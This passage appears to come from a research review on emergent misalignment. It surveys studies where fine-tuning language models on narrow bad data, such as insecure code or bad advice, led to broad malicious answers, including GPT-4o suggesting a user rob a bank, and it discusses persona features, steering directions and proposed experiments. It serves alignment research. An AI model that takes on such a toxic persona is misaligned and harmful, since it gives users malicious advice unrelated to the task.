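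Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions, and a student from the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from a different model did not improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. Transfer again depended on the shared model, but the teacher had learned to count letters in earlier training.

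### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also produce unwanted traits without a teacher that has them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the insecure code was requested for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

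*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find out what had changed, these OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text. They compared how active each of its roughly 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and tested which ones could steer the model's behaviour.

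The most effective feature, "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other most effective features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes the advice more likely, which lowers the loss. The same character also gives bad answers on other subjects, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

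Their reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. Rewarding models for incorrect answers also made them broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number that gives little information about how a villain should behave. Most of that information presumably came from the pretrained model.

Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in its activity shared a large component across four unrelated subjects. Removing the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

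This is good evidence that fine-tuning can use existing structure. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is less clear that they are specifically responsible for the spread to other subjects. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, and leaves open where the structure came from.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) offers a partial answer. In OLMo-3-7B, directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished model, though they kept changing throughout pretraining. They formed about as early as induction heads did in some other models, and those heads mostly had to be built.

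### Evidence against a single evil persona

Later experiments challenge the idea that fine-tuning turns on one general evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Questions closer to the data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Prompts that told a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such pattern.

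Misalignment also depended on the data's format. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. In OLMo, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar in models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice (cosine 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

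*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the features with the largest changes during fine-tuning seemed unrelated to alignment. But in every model tested, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger, while features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker.

These results are evidence against one switch that works for all datasets, but they don't show that fine-tuning builds the misbehaviour from nothing. Li and colleagues calculated their distances in the original model, so its existing representations helped determine where the misbehaviour spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. The disagreement is mostly about which pretrained structure matters.

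There is also some doubt about how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign their model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly rapid realignment at first, but traced much of it to differences in response length between the datasets. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the reason for the broad generalisation as contested.

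Changing the pretraining text has not reliably prevented the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one pretrained on filtered data and one pretrained with extra text about alignment. These two behaved better before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. If a toxic persona is responsible, it probably doesn't depend on a narrow set of documents that developers can easily remove.

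### Solutions close to the pretrained weights

Gradient descent may not even be necessary for selecting behaviours from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to all the weights of a language model and measured how often its performance on a task improved. For weights θ, a score *s* and a random change *r*, they define the density of solutions as the probability that

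*s*(θ + *r*) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*,

where *m* is the required improvement. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, larger models had a higher density. Most of the useful changes were specialised, improving some tasks and making others worse.

Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method. In one experiment, they tried 5,000 random changes, kept the best, and let the resulting models vote on each answer. Across tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, guessing with 50 voters mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of training compute. If 1% of nearby weight settings are useful, 5,000 guesses will contain about 50 of them. (Some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers instead of better reasoning.)

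Another experiment compared trained and untrained starting points in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without pretraining, 1,000 small random changes barely affected the network's predictions, and none produced a good solution. After pretraining on several types of curve, random changes of the same kind produced many different continuations, including good ones for a straight line. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already predicted them so well that random changes could not improve it.

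This result makes "selection" a much more literal description of training after pretraining than before it. It also fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can work with many random subsets of a pretrained model's weights, though neither result explains how pretraining produces such a starting point. Gan and Isola looked for useful skills, so their results don't show how common harmful behaviours are near the pretrained weights. A search that rewarded bad advice could test this directly.

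### Tracing a behaviour back to the random weights

Researchers could trace an unwanted behaviour to the random weights by extending the test suggested earlier for a model's goals. For example, they could pretrain a small language model from ten random starts, using ten different orders of the same text for each, then fine-tune all 100 models on the same bad advice and compare how often they misbehaved on other subjects. If models from one start misbehaved unusually often regardless of the order of the text, that would be evidence that the random weights influenced the behaviour. The influence would be small if models with the same start varied as much as models with different starts.

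If an unwanted trait developed from some random starting weights but not others, that difference would not show what caused it. For modular addition, Ding and colleagues could strengthen one frequency in the random embedding and check whether it survived training. To do the same for a toxic persona, researchers would first have to find something measurable in the random weights that makes the persona more likely to develop, and it is unclear what that would be.

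None of these studies ran the full experiment. Tang and colleagues came closest by comparing Pythia models with different random starting weights but the same data order. However, they measured how well preferences passed between models, not whether some starting weights made a model more prone to misbehave. They also had to retrain two of the models after finding that the published models meant to differ only in their starting weights had the same ones.

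Askin and colleagues used a setting in which the experiment would take much less compute. They pretrained a small model on artificial tasks in which every question had two coherent answers. They then trained it to give the first answer to every question, and finally to give the second answer to one type of question. The second answer spread to other questions, especially on tasks that the model had learned well. For one hard task, it spread more widely when the pretraining data contained more second answers.

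The original experiment varied the data, but a follow-up could keep the data fixed and vary the random starting weights. The two answers are arbitrary and neither is harmful, so the results might not apply to real misbehaviour. But they would show whether the starting weights can affect how far a narrow change spreads.
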